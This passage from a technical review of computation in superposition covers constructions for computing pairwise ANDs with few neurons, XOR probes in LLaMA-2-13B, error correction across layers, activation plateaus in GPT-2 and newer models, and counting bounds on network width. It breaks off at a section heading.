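where output i should equal |xᵢ|. A single hidden ReLU responds to changes in xᵢ on only one side of zero, but the absolute value rises on both sides. A separate circuit therefore needs two neurons per feature, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six hidden neurons, the trained network found exactly this solution.

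The main experiment had 100 features and 40 hidden neurons, enough for 20 separate circuits. When each feature was present in at least 30% of inputs, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons began to serve several. At 3%, a small number of neurons handled many of the less important features, and at 0.1% all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others.

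Elhage and colleagues traced how two features share a neuron in one network with limited superposition. In their example, the neuron has input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2, so it computes A = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2) and sends A/2 to the first output and 2A to the second. The neuron responds to positive values of feature 1 and negative values of feature 2.

Because the weights are unequal, feature 2 barely interferes with the first output, but feature 1 strongly excites the second, where it should have no effect. A second neuron corrects this by inhibiting the second output whenever feature 1 is positive. In the table, this neuron is ReLU(x₁) with an output weight of −5, an illustrative value.

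| Input | Correct outputs | First output | Second output, no inhibition | Second output, with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | 1, 1 | 5/4 | 5 | 0 |

In the first row, the inhibition pushes the second output down to −1, and the output ReLU turns this into 0. The arrangement produces an error only when both features are present, as in the last row. A neuron used only for inhibition would cancel out the benefit of sharing, so the arrangement helps only if that neuron also contributes to other outputs.

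This was the paper's only experiment on computation, and only its hidden layer was in superposition. Each input feature had its own coordinate, so the 40 hidden neurons received the inputs without interference. Each of the 100 outputs also had its own ReLU to remove errors. A layer inside a larger network would have to take inputs and return results in superposition, with no dedicated ReLU to clean up each result before the next layer uses it.

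The experiment also gives little evidence of how much computation the sharing added. Feature i had an importance of 0.8ⁱ, so the first 20 features accounted for about 99% of the total importance. A network that computed those 20 exactly and ignored the rest would have had very little loss. Elhage and colleagues point out that comparing losses at different sparsities doesn't measure the gain, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

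"Toy Models of Superposition" leaves open which kinds of computation superposition allows and whether the absolute value is typical of them, since it depends on only one feature while an AND combines two. The paper's experiment with 100 functions and 40 neurons does not establish how the required width grows with the number of functions, and neither does the sum of squares studied by Scherlis and colleagues.

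## Computing all pairwise ANDs with few neurons

Unlike the absolute value, the universal AND combines every feature with every other. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) require a single layer to ε-linearly represent the AND of every pair of m Boolean features when at most k of the features are active. The read-off vectors belong to whichever later part of the network uses the result, so they don't count towards the layer's width.

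The obvious solution, with one ReLU neuron for each pair, makes no errors but takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

ANDs are a natural test case because every function of 0-or-1 features is a weighted sum of the features, their ANDs and a constant. For example, xᵢ OR xⱼ equals xᵢ + xⱼ − (xᵢ AND xⱼ). The XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is active, equals xᵢ + xⱼ − 2(xᵢ AND xⱼ).

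The allowed error has to be small for this to work. Even the best linear estimate of an AND, (xᵢ + xⱼ)/2 − 1/4, is too inaccurate. Vaintrob and colleagues give the example of a later layer that has to count how many of "1 AND 2" and "3 AND 4" are true. The two linear estimates add up to (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 1/2. The estimates for "1 AND 3" and "2 AND 4" have the same sum, so the count doesn't depend on how the features are paired.

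### Random subsets of the inputs

The construction starts with features that each have their own input coordinate:

1. Each neuron receives each feature with probability p, independently of the others. The weight is 1 if it receives the feature and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Every neuron has a bias of −1. Its output is therefore the number of active features in its subset minus 1, or 0 if none are active.
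3. To read the AND of features i and j, average the outputs of all neurons that receive both.

With m = 1,000 features, d = 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, each neuron receives about 50 features, so about 1,250 pairs share it. A given pair has about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons in common, and a given triple has about 1.25. There are about 50 times as many pairs as neurons.

Suppose only features i and j are active. Each of their 25 shared neurons receives a total input of 2 and outputs 1, so the average output is 1. A third active feature also connects to about 1.25 of these neurons and raises their output to 2, so the average rises to about 1.05.

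If only feature i is active, the shared neurons receive 1 and correctly output 0. If a second feature outside the pair is also active, about 1.25 of them output 1, and the read-off is about 0.05.

If neither i nor j is active, a shared neuron fires only if it receives at least two other active features. Any particular two are both active with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so this error is much smaller.

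The errors are never negative, and each additional active feature adds to them. On average, the read-off is 1 + (k − 2)p if both features of the pair are active and (k − 1)p if only one is.

| Active features in the pair | Correct answer | Average read-off, 3 active in total | Average read-off, 10 active in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| one | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| neither | 0 | 0.007 | 0.10 |

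The construction therefore needs kp to be well below 1. With ten active features, the example layer is already close to failing.

### The worst pair

These are averages, but the universal AND has to work for every pair on every input. The number of neurons a pair shares varies around 25, and the binomial distribution predicts that about three of the 499,500 pairs share six or fewer. For such a pair, one neuron that also receives a third active feature causes an error of at least 1/6, compared with 1/25 for a typical pair.

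The overlap with third features also varies. There are almost 500 million ways to choose a pair and a third feature, and in a few dozen of them the third feature connects to at least half of the pair's neurons. In those cases, if the third feature and one feature of the pair are active, the read-off is at least 1/2 when it should be 0. So a few read-offs can fail completely even when the expected error is 0.05 and only two features are active.

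Vaintrob and colleagues rule out such failures with the same kind of argument that proves many nearly perpendicular directions exist. The chance that any one overlap is far from its expected size falls exponentially as that size grows, while the number of overlaps is only a fixed power of m. The total chance of failure is therefore small if the expected sizes are large compared with log m. According to *Computation in Superposition*, a short summary of the post's mathematics, p must exceed roughly √(2 ln m/d), or 0.037 in the example, just to give every pair at least one neuron.

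The same layer performs badly under a squared-error loss. With two active features, exactly one AND is true, so a network that returned 0 for every pair would have a total squared error of 1. The example layer has a total of about 60, most of it from small errors on the 497,503 pairs in which neither feature is active. Vaintrob and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that the next computation depends on whether a particular AND is clearly true or false, but they concede that a network trained on squared error may learn a different solution.

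### What the first theorem guarantees

Hänni and colleagues set p = (log m)²/√d. Each pair then shares about (log m)⁴ neurons whatever the width, while a triple shares about (log m)⁶/√d. The fraction of a pair's neurons that a third feature can disturb therefore falls as the layer gets wider. They conclude that, for a fixed k, a width of order

d = (log m)⁸/ε²

is enough. This is polylogarithmic, meaning that it grows like a power of log m and eventually more slowly than any power of m itself. The obvious solution grows like m².

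The formula is much less favorable at realistic sizes. For a million features and an error of 0.1, (log₂ m)⁸/ε² is about 2.5 × 10¹², five times as many neurons as the obvious solution needs.

Part of this comes from slack in the proof. For fixed k, the largest error that Hänni and colleagues derive in any case of the proof is of order (log m)²/√d, which would allow a width of (log m)⁴/ε². For a million features and an error of 0.1, that is about 16 million neurons, far fewer than the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Both figures leave out constants and the dependence on k, so neither reliably estimates the width a network would need.

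*Computation in Superposition* tests the construction at a size taken from Anthropic's work on a small language model, with about 4,000 features, 500 neurons and 10 to 20 active features. Keeping errors low requires p well below 0.05 to 0.1, but giving every pair of features a neuron requires p above 0.18. At p = 0.03, only 36% of pairs share a neuron, so the layer can't compute the other ANDs. Vaintrob and colleagues expected that if real networks do anything of this kind, they do it in an importantly different way to keep errors low at finite width.

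### Inputs that are already in superposition

Now suppose the m features are represented in superposition in d dimensions, with nearly perpendicular directions. The layer can read each feature using its direction and then sum the features in each of the same random subsets as before. Both steps are linear, so one weight matrix can do both. Each neuron's weight vector is the sum of the directions of the features in its subset.

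The new difficulty is interference from inactive features. Each neuron reads about pm features, and an active feature elsewhere adds an error of about 1/√d to each reading. These errors have random signs and add up to about √(pm/d). When the total approaches 1, neurons fire when they shouldn't, so p has to stay below d/m. But p also has to be above 1/√d, ignoring logarithms, or some pairs will have no neurons in common. Both conditions can hold only if d is greater than m^(2/3).

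The abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper gives this same figure, Õ(m^(2/3)) neurons, for the universal AND with inputs in superposition, but their theorem on the same task gives Õ(√m/ε²). Both are upper bounds, so they don't contradict each other. The theorem's bound is stronger, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The exponent 2/3 also appears in their theorem on deep circuits, whose error-correction layers can handle about d^1.5 features, so the exponent in the abstract may come from there. The proof sketch for √m uses the construction just described but omits the detailed error calculation that is supposed to give √m. By the estimate above, a layer with d = √m would have interference of about d^(1/4) at each neuron, much larger than the signal. For this construction, m^(2/3) is therefore better supported. A different construction by Hänni and colleagues, which uses random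 weights, needs fewer neurons than either.

When only some of the ANDs are needed, Vaintrob and colleagues assign each required pair of features a small random set of neurons and connect both features to that set. Each neuron then receives only the features in the pairs assigned to it. The layer can compute d² chosen ANDs, up to logarithmic factors, or roughly one per weight. This holds even if the number of available features grows faster than any fixed power of d.

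That is close to the limit. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, computing m′ outputs requires at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. The universal AND can use fewer because it is one fixed task, whereas their bound applies to networks that must be able to compute any task from a large family.

### Larger ANDs and squared activations

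The same method works for the AND of n features. The bias becomes −(n − 1), so that a neuron fires only if at least n of its features are active, and the read-off averages the neurons that receive all n. With p = 0.05, a layer of 200,000 neurons gives each triple an average of 25 neurons. The layer still has far fewer neurons than the 166 million triples among 1,000 features. Accuracy falls as n grows, because larger groups share fewer neurons. At a given width, p therefore has to be larger, and every extra active feature adds an error of about p.

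A layer built for pairs can also supply triples. Write A₁₂ for the average output of the neurons that receive features 1 and 2, and A₁₂₃ for the average over those that receive all three. *Computation in Superposition* gives the formula

1 AND 2 AND 3 ≈ A₁₂ + A₁₃ + A₂₃ − A₁₂₃.

If all three features are active, this is about 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If only features 1 and 2 are active, it is about 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0. Every triple of features must now have some neurons in common, so p or d has to be larger than for pairs alone.

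By computing ANDs of all sizes up to n, one layer can make every function of up to n features readable. Vaintrob and colleagues speculate that real language models may use this in attention, which compares a "query" from the current word with "keys" from earlier words. A key can't depend on a later word's query, but if it makes all small functions of its own word's features readable, the query can select any of them.

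A circuit of two-input gates with L steps can depend on 2ᴸ features, so Hänni and colleagues' single-layer construction needs a width that grows exponentially with L. Using one layer per step avoids this exponential growth, but the network then has to stop errors from building up.

If the neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, much less width is enough. The AND of two features with values 0 and 1 is their product, and

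xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

Suppose the features are in superposition in r dimensions, with activations a. Each feature xᵢ can be read off approximately as φᵢ · a, so (φᵢ · a)(φⱼ · a) is approximately xᵢxⱼ. This expands into a weighted sum of products of two coordinates of a. By the identity above, all of these products can be obtained from r(r + 1)/2 neurons that square each coordinate and each sum of two different coordinates. One fixed layer of this size therefore makes the AND of every pair of features readable, whatever the feature directions are.

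For r = 140, this takes 9,870 neurons. The errors come from overlaps between feature directions, which are typically about 1/√140 ≈ 0.08. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with r, and r is about √(2d), so the number of features can grow faster than any power of d. The advantage over ReLUs surprised Vaintrob and colleagues, because the choice of activation function usually makes little difference to what a network can express, and they listed it as an open problem.

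### Layers with random weights

Hänni and colleagues then adapted the idea behind the quadratic case to ReLUs and found that random weights are enough. With weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and biases set to zero, a layer of width Õ(1/ε²) makes all the pairwise ANDs readable to within ε with high probability.

The read-off vector for features i and j depends only on the signs of each neuron's weights for i and j. A neuron counts positively if the two signs match and negatively if they differ. The same scale factor applies to all neurons.

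If feature i is inactive, its weight has no effect on any neuron's output, so the sign of that weight is random and independent of the output. Positive and negative contributions therefore cancel on average, and the read-off is close to 0. The same is true if feature j is inactive.

If both features are active, each neuron adds the two weights. The sum is further from zero when the weights have the same sign than when they have opposite signs. Sums are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the ReLU keeps only the positive ones, so neurons with matching signs have the larger average output. With weights of variance 1 and no other active features, the averages are about 0.80 for matching signs and 0.33 for opposite signs. The scale factor turns this difference into a read-off of 1.

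For 10,000 neurons and two active features, the typical error works out at about 0.04, similar to that of the designed layer. The largest error over all pairs and all such inputs should be about 0.3. The errors are proportional to 1/√d and roughly proportional to k.

Inputs in superposition add little difficulty here. A random matrix turns the nearly perpendicular feature directions into nearly independent random weights, one for each feature at each neuron. The layer does not decode the individual features, so interference from the inactive ones does not build up. Hänni and colleagues can therefore let m be any fixed power of d, which shows that neither √m nor m^(2/3) is a real limit for a single layer.

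The proof requires all inputs to have about the same length, which holds if exactly k features are always active. The difference between matching and opposite signs depends on what else is active, so a scale factor that is right for two active features is wrong for ten. To handle a varying number of active features, Hänni and colleagues add two layers that bring all inputs to the same length.

The theorem changes what a network would have to learn. Vaintrob and colleagues had already suspected that a network might contain circuits for ANDs by default. Training would then only have to find the read-off vector for each function the network needs. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

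### Marks's XOR probes

The first application was to a puzzle about language models. Researchers often test whether a model's activations carry some property of the text by training a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activations. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that when a language model linearly represents two features, it often represents their XOR too, even if the XOR has no obvious use. In *What's Up with LLMs Representing XORs of Arbitrary Features?* (2024), Sam Marks writes that he found this "absolutely bonkers" and tried to disprove it with experiments.

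Marks used the weak standard of separability, which requires only that a probe classify inputs correctly. By this standard, AND and OR need no extra computation, since each can be read from the sum of the two features with a different threshold. XOR does need it, because XOR is true only for the middle value of the sum, which no single threshold can isolate.

The inputs were short statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". Marks took the layer 14 activations of the language model LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop and trained a probe for the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains the word *not*". The probe was almost perfectly accurate, although there seems to be no reason for a model to track this combination. Another probe, for texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", was also almost perfectly accurate,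 and Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

The universal AND offers an explanation, because a layer that makes every AND readable also makes every XOR readable. Vaintrob and colleagues presented this as proof that a network can feasibly make all pairwise XORs readable. Hänni and colleagues later suggested that their theorem on random layers could account for the result.

As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights and repeated the experiment. Probes could still read "starts with Alice" and "contains *not*", but the XOR probe did no better than 75%, the accuracy a probe for OR automatically gets on XOR. If random layers were the whole explanation, the XOR probe should have done better on the shuffled model.

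The control isn't decisive, though. The theorem guarantees that a good read-off vector exists, but Marks had to learn one from about 2,400 statements in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The theorem also assumes sparse features. One person who replied to Marks passed artificial inputs through ten random layers and found that probes could read XORs only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Every feature in those inputs was nonzero, so without the copies there were as many active features as dimensions, and in that case the theorem predicts large errors.

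Other replies proposed explanations that depend on training. A model might compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, for example because both compete for the same attention heads, and a probe could pick up this difference. Shah thought some XORs might be useful to the model and others accidental by-products. A later reply reported that small networks trained to compute other Boolean functions also make XORs readable, because both use the same circuitry.

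It is also unclear how general the observation is. One researcher tested a different model on product reviews and got above 90% accuracy for the separate features but at most 75% for their XOR. Another used Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, and found that an XOR probe exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

"Arbitrary" also can't include the XOR of every subset of features, because a proof in the same discussion shows that making all of these separable for n features takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B, which has 5,120 dimensions, could not do this for 25 features. The bound doesn't rule out the XORs of all pairs, which are far fewer.

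### Readable is not the same as used

If a random layer makes hundreds of thousands of functions readable, a successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses the probed function. In the example with 1,000 features, all 499,500 ANDs are readable to some accuracy before any training. If the next layer has 10,000 neurons, it has only 10,000 read-offs, so it can't use most of the ANDs separately.

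Hänni and colleagues warn that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance in a concept may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept. They extend the warning to features found by sparse autoencoders, which learn directions from activations without labels. Shi and colleagues likewise place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. Stronger claims require an intervention, in which a researcher changes the feature inside the network and measures the effect on the output. Marks's probes only read activations, so they don't show whether LLaMA-2-13B uses the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

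There is indirect evidence that the model treats such XORs differently from ordinary features. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature A on texts in which feature B is always absent. A and "A XOR B" are identical on these texts, so if both were equally prominent in the activations, the probe would rely on both equally. On texts where B is always present, the XOR has the opposite value to A, so the two contributions would cancel and the probe would do no better than chance. Marks points out that real probes often work reasonably well on new texts, which suggests that the XORs are much less prominent. In the LLaMA experiment, "Alice" and "not" appeared in the first three principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. This is consistent with the XOR being a by-product, but also with the model using it only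 a little.

The designed layer raises a similar question, because it has two correct descriptions. It computes 499,500 ANDs, each spread over about 25 neurons, and also 10,000 functions of the form "at least two of these 50 features are active", one per neuron. The second description is shorter. Vaintrob and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on which functions later layers take as inputs. They say it would be silly to describe the network in terms of ANDs if its output were simply the sum of all 10,000 neurons.

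## Stopping errors from building up over many layers

In a deep network, each layer takes its inputs from the approximate outputs of the layer before it. Suppose a layer multiplies the largest incoming read-off error by a factor c and adds a new error η of its own. The error after t layers, eₜ, then follows

eₜ₊₁ = c·eₜ + η, so that eₙ = cⁿ·e₀ + η·(cⁿ − 1)/(c − 1).

A neuron that adds two read-offs to compute their AND has c = 2. If e₀ and η are both 0.01, the error is 0.31 after four layers and 0.63 after five. An error above 1/2 can make a 0 look like a 1.

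Hänni and colleagues derive a bound in which a layer with random weights multiplies incoming errors by √k, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of active features. With ten active features, an error of 0.01 could therefore grow to 1 in four layers, even if no layer added new error.

Making the layers wider is an inefficient way to control errors. Interference shrinks like 1/√d, so halving it takes four times as many neurons, and if c = 2 this allows only one more layer. Ten more layers would need about a million times the width.

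If c is below 1, the error instead settles at η/(1 − c). With c = 1/2 and η = 0.01, the error settles at 0.02, however deep the network is. A deep network therefore needs some step that shrinks errors.

### Rounding a single feature

Because a Boolean feature can only be 0 or 1, a layer can round a slightly wrong read-off to the nearer of the two. Two ReLUs are enough:

round(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3).

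| Read-off | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any error below 1/3 disappears. Between 1/3 and 2/3 the function has a slope of 3, so it triples small differences there.

Rounding only works if there is a known gap between the values of present and absent features, which separability doesn't guarantee. If the gap were 0.001, the function would need a slope of 1,000, which would also multiply any noise in the gap by 1,000. In Hänni and colleagues' example of a square of inputs, the gap can be arbitrarily small, so no further layer can reliably compute the AND of the square's two separable features. An ε-linear representation with ε below 1/3 guarantees a gap of at least 1/3, which the rounding function stretches to 1.

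### Rounding many features with shared neurons

Rounding each feature separately takes two ReLUs per feature, which a network with more features than neurons can't afford. The error-correction layer of Hänni and colleagues rounds sums of many features instead:

1. Assign each feature to a random set of neurons, including each neuron with probability 1/√(kd). Give the feature a random sign, +1 or −1, at each of its neurons.
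2. Let each neuron read all the features assigned to it from the noisy input, multiply each by its sign and add them up. One weight matrix does all of this.
3. Round each sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. This takes a staircase of four copies of the rounding function, or eight ReLUs.
4. To read a feature from the result, multiply the output of each of its neurons by the feature's sign there, and take the average.

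Without errors, every sum in step 2 would be a whole number. It would be 0 if none of the neuron's features were active and 1 or −1 if exactly one was. Rounding restores these whole numbers as long as the total error at the neuron is below 1/3.

In a network with a million neurons, two million features and four active features, each feature has about 500 neurons, and each neuron reads about 1,000 features. The typical incoming error is √(k/d), or 0.002. Because the signs of the errors are random, 1,000 of them add up to about 0.002 × √1,000 ≈ 0.06, which is small enough for rounding to remove.

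The new read-offs still have errors because active features sometimes share neurons. In the example, the three other active features share on average 0.75 neurons with the feature being read, and each shared neuron shifts the read-off by 1/500. The outgoing error is again about 0.002 and no longer depends on the incoming one. But if the incoming errors were ten times larger, the sums would be off by about 0.6 and more than half of the neurons would round to the wrong number.

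The exponent 1.5 in the final theorem comes from the same calculation. Each neuron reads about m/√(kd) features, so incoming errors of size ε add up to about ε·√(m/√(kd)). For a fixed k and ε of order 1/√d, the total stays below 1/3 as long as m is at most a small constant times d^1.5.

The constant matters a lot in practice. For a million neurons, d^1.5 is a billion, but with a billion features each neuron would read 500,000 of them and the total error would be about 1.4, so the layer would fail. Even the example with two million features has eight million ReLUs, because each rounding step uses eight of them. The layer handles more features than it has ReLUs only at much larger widths.

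### The theorem for deep circuits

Hänni and colleagues alternate these correction layers with layers that compute ANDs. Their theorem concerns a Boolean circuit that computes up to m values at each of L steps. A network of width

d = Õ(m^(2/3)·k²)

and depth 2L emulates the circuit, where L can be any fixed power of m. For a fixed k, this means that a network of width d can emulate circuits of width about d^1.5, up to logarithmic factors.

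The circuit must have at most k values equal to 1 at every step. A step that negated all the features would violate this, since nearly all of its outputs would be 1. The required width also grows as k², so for k = 10, ignoring logarithmic factors, the formula gives a width below m only if the circuit has more than a million values per step.

The theorem allows the network to fail on a negligible fraction of inputs, meaning one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/m. The network can be so deep because, although the chances of failure add up over the layers, the total stays negligible even when the number of layers grows like a power of m. For a fixed k, there are also few enough sparse inputs that some choice of the random weights works on all of them.

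The published proof is incomplete. Shi and colleagues describe it in their September 2026 survey as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. In the appendix, the proof for the correction layer breaks off mid-sentence, and a related lemma contains a reminder to check one of the bounds. The rounding argument is simple and makes the growth rate plausible, but the exact conditions on k and ε are less certain.

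Adler and Shavit also prevent errors from building up, but they do it by recovering the features exactly and re-encoding them after each computation. Both methods rely on the features being Boolean, because a feature that can take any value between 0 and 1 has no correct value to round to. Hänni and colleagues list this restriction as a limitation of their work.

### Plateaus around real activations

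If trained networks correct errors by something like rounding, small changes to a layer's activations should barely affect later layers, and the effect should rise sharply once the changes are large enough. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions.

They gave the model texts of ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the last token, they rotated the vector of activations entering the second layer towards a random direction, without changing its length. They then measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

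Rotating a real activation vector barely changed the predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees. A rotation of this size moves the tip of the vector by 68% of its length, so the predictions are stable over a wide range. With artificial vectors drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

Heimersheim and Mendel explain this in terms of sparse features. They assume that a real activation contains about 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random perturbation slightly changes the values read off for most features, and error correction would remove these small changes.

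However, the numbers don't fit the explicit construction very well. With 100 equally strong features in 768 dimensions and random directions, the typical interference √(k/d) would be 0.36, which exceeds the tolerance of 1/3 even before a neuron adds up several readings. If GPT-2 corrects errors, it probably uses some other method, or its features overlap less than random ones. Hänni and colleagues cite the plateaus only as "weak evidence" for an error-correcting mechanism.

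In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) extended the test to newer models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The residual stream is the vector at each token that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. They took this vector after the first layer for two prompts, moved from one vector to the other in 50 steps, and measured how far the final layer's activations had moved at each step.

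One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different *stable regions*, where small changes barely affect the output, and that similar prompts share a region.

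They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In untrained models with random weights, the output changed at an almost constant rate. A random layer makes pairwise ANDs readable without training, but these experiments give no evidence that it also corrects errors.

Stable regions are also much larger than the regions in which a network's activation functions are linear. As the output crossed one boundary between stable regions, hundreds or thousands of the units that control the MLP neurons switched sign. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behavior in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they didn't explain why.

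### Many layers, each with a small effect

*Activation Plateaus* (2025), a report from a PIBBSS summer fellowship, investigates the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. It describes a gradual process in which each successive layer makes the plateaus flatter and the jump between them steeper. The number of layers between the change and the measurement matters most, although early layers have a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

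The team then replaced each attention block's output with its average over all the steps between the two prompts, and the plateaus remained almost the same. When they did this to the MLP blocks, the plateaus disappeared. This agrees with the theory in one respect, since the theory's correction layers are MLPs.

They also measured how strongly each MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. Outputs were more sensitive near the jump than on the plateaus, and the effects of successive layers roughly multiplied. This means the factor c in the recurrence at the start depends on where the activations are. Over 36 layers, for example, c = 0.9 would shrink a difference to about 2% of its original size, and c = 1.2 would enlarge it about 700 times.

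The construction has dedicated correction layers that remove small errors completely in one step. GPT-2 Large seems to spread error correction over all its MLPs, each of which has a modest effect. A trained network could control errors this way, but the theorem doesn't cover such a network.

### Normalisation and ordinary robustness

Plateaus could have causes unrelated to superposition, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the activations before each attention and MLP block. If this rescaling cancelled part of a perturbation, the output would look more stable than the features are.

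Several results suggest that normalisation isn't the whole explanation. Janiak and colleagues' untrained models also had normalisation layers, but no clear plateaus. In a reply to comments on the 2024 report, Heimersheim mentioned a small test in which he perturbed the 12th layer instead of the second. The difference between perturbing towards real activations and towards random ones disappeared, so the final normalisation and the conversion into probabilities probably don't cause that difference.

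The most direct test used a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed layer normalisation. *Activation Plateaus* reports that this version had almost the same plateaus as the original. But it was first trained with normalisation and then trained further without it, so other parts of the model may have learned to do what normalisation did. The paper also reports that activations become shorter near the jump. A change of a given size rotates a short vector more than a long one, and normalisation passes this larger rotation on, so it may sharpen the jumps in models that have it.

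In his comments on the 2024 report, Lawrence Chan, who coauthored *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proposed a more general alternative explanation for the plateaus. A well-trained model has to give similar answers to inputs that differ in unimportant ways. For example, a multiple-choice question has the same answer whichever worked examples come before it, even though they change the activations slightly. The model should therefore be stable around real activations, but nothing in training makes it stable around random vectors that it never encounters. Chan concluded that the plateaus follow from correct behavior and linear representations, with or without superposition.

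Heimersheim agreed that his results couldn't show whether GPT-2 uses superposition. But he objected that Chan had explained why a model *should* be insensitive to small changes, not how it suppresses them. He argued that some mechanism must still do this, and he considered "error correction" a fair name for it. The later finding that MLPs create the plateaus supports him on this point, but it doesn't answer Chan's objection, because an MLP could learn to suppress small changes even if every feature had its own dimension.

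### Tests for individual features

A more specific prediction is that the network corrects each feature separately. Suppose a layer removes changes below 1/3 from each read-off. A perturbation of length 1 along a single feature direction changes that feature's read-off by 1, which is too large for the layer to remove. A perturbation of the same length spread evenly over ten perpendicular feature directions changes each read-off by only 0.32, so the layer removes all of it. Perturbations along true feature directions should therefore take effect at shorter lengths than perturbations in other directions.

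Heimersheim and Mendel tried to test this in 2024 without knowing the feature directions. They assumed that two real activations differ in relatively few features, and found that moving towards another real activation changed GPT-2's predictions sooner than moving in a random direction. But Lee (2024) explains that the random directions were a flawed baseline, because computing them involved subtracting the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying that the flawed baseline might largely explain its result. The plateau result doesn't depend on this comparison.

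Features from sparse autoencoders have not behaved as predicted either. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from such features in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* and found no plateaus like those around real activations. The learned directions may differ from the features that GPT-2 uses, or the artificial combinations may lack some property of real activations.

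More recent experiments use contrastive directions, which researchers obtain by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, for example English from Mandarin. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) tests three such directions, for a natural language, a programming language and gender, in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. Random directions and directions from sparse autoencoders needed far larger perturbations to have a similar effect. This fits feature-by-feature correction, but also the simpler explanation that models respond most to directions they use.

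*Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* adds a better control by comparing contrastive directions with mixtures of them. It covers six models and more concepts, including sentiment and verb tense, and reports that the models respond more strongly to the pure directions than to the mixtures. The simpler explanation doesn't predict this difference, because the mixtures also consist of directions that the model uses. If the model responded linearly and the directions had independent effects, a mixture would on average produce as large a response as a pure direction of the same length. The result therefore supports the idea that models apply something like a threshold to individual features better than the plateaus do. It still doesn't show that those features outnumber the dimensions, since thresholds would also help a network that stored each feature separately.

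## Upper limits on what a network can compute in superposition

The constructions so far show how many neurons are enough for a task. Proving a limit is harder, because the proof has to cover every possible construction. Adler and Shavit proved such a limit in 2024 by counting how many different tasks a network can perform when only its parameters (its weights and biases) may change.

### Counting the settings of a network

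Suppose a network has to output the ANDs of m′ given pairs of features, and its designer may choose which AND appears at which output. When m′ = 3, the ANDs have 3! = 6 possible orders. The architecture is the same for all six, so each order needs different parameters. Two bits have only four settings, so the parameters must contain at least three bits.

There are m′! possible orders, and for almost all of them the parameters need at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits.

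To convert the lower bound on bits into a lower bound on neurons, Adler and Shavit assume that each layer has a d × d weight matrix and that the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed. The network then holds a constant multiple of d² bits, so d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Extra layers or more precise weights reduce the number of neurons required, but not the number of bits.

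The argument doesn't depend on how the network computes its outputs, so the bound holds for any activation function. It doesn't depend on the logic of the task either, since the same count applies to a network that only reorders its m input features. The bound therefore measures how much information it takes to specify which input goes where, and it would be just as high if computing ANDs took no resources.

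Allowing errors lowers the bound only a little. Adler and Shavit test the network on m′ inputs, each of which activates one of the listed pairs, because a network that always answered 0 could be right on nearly all pairs of features. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of these inputs, two orders that differ on more than a fraction 2ε of them still can't share a parameter setting, since no single set of answers is within ε of both. There is a set of at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orders in which every two differ by this much. With 10% errors, the requirement for a million ANDs falls from 18.5 to 14.5 million bits.

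### What 10,000 neurons can compute

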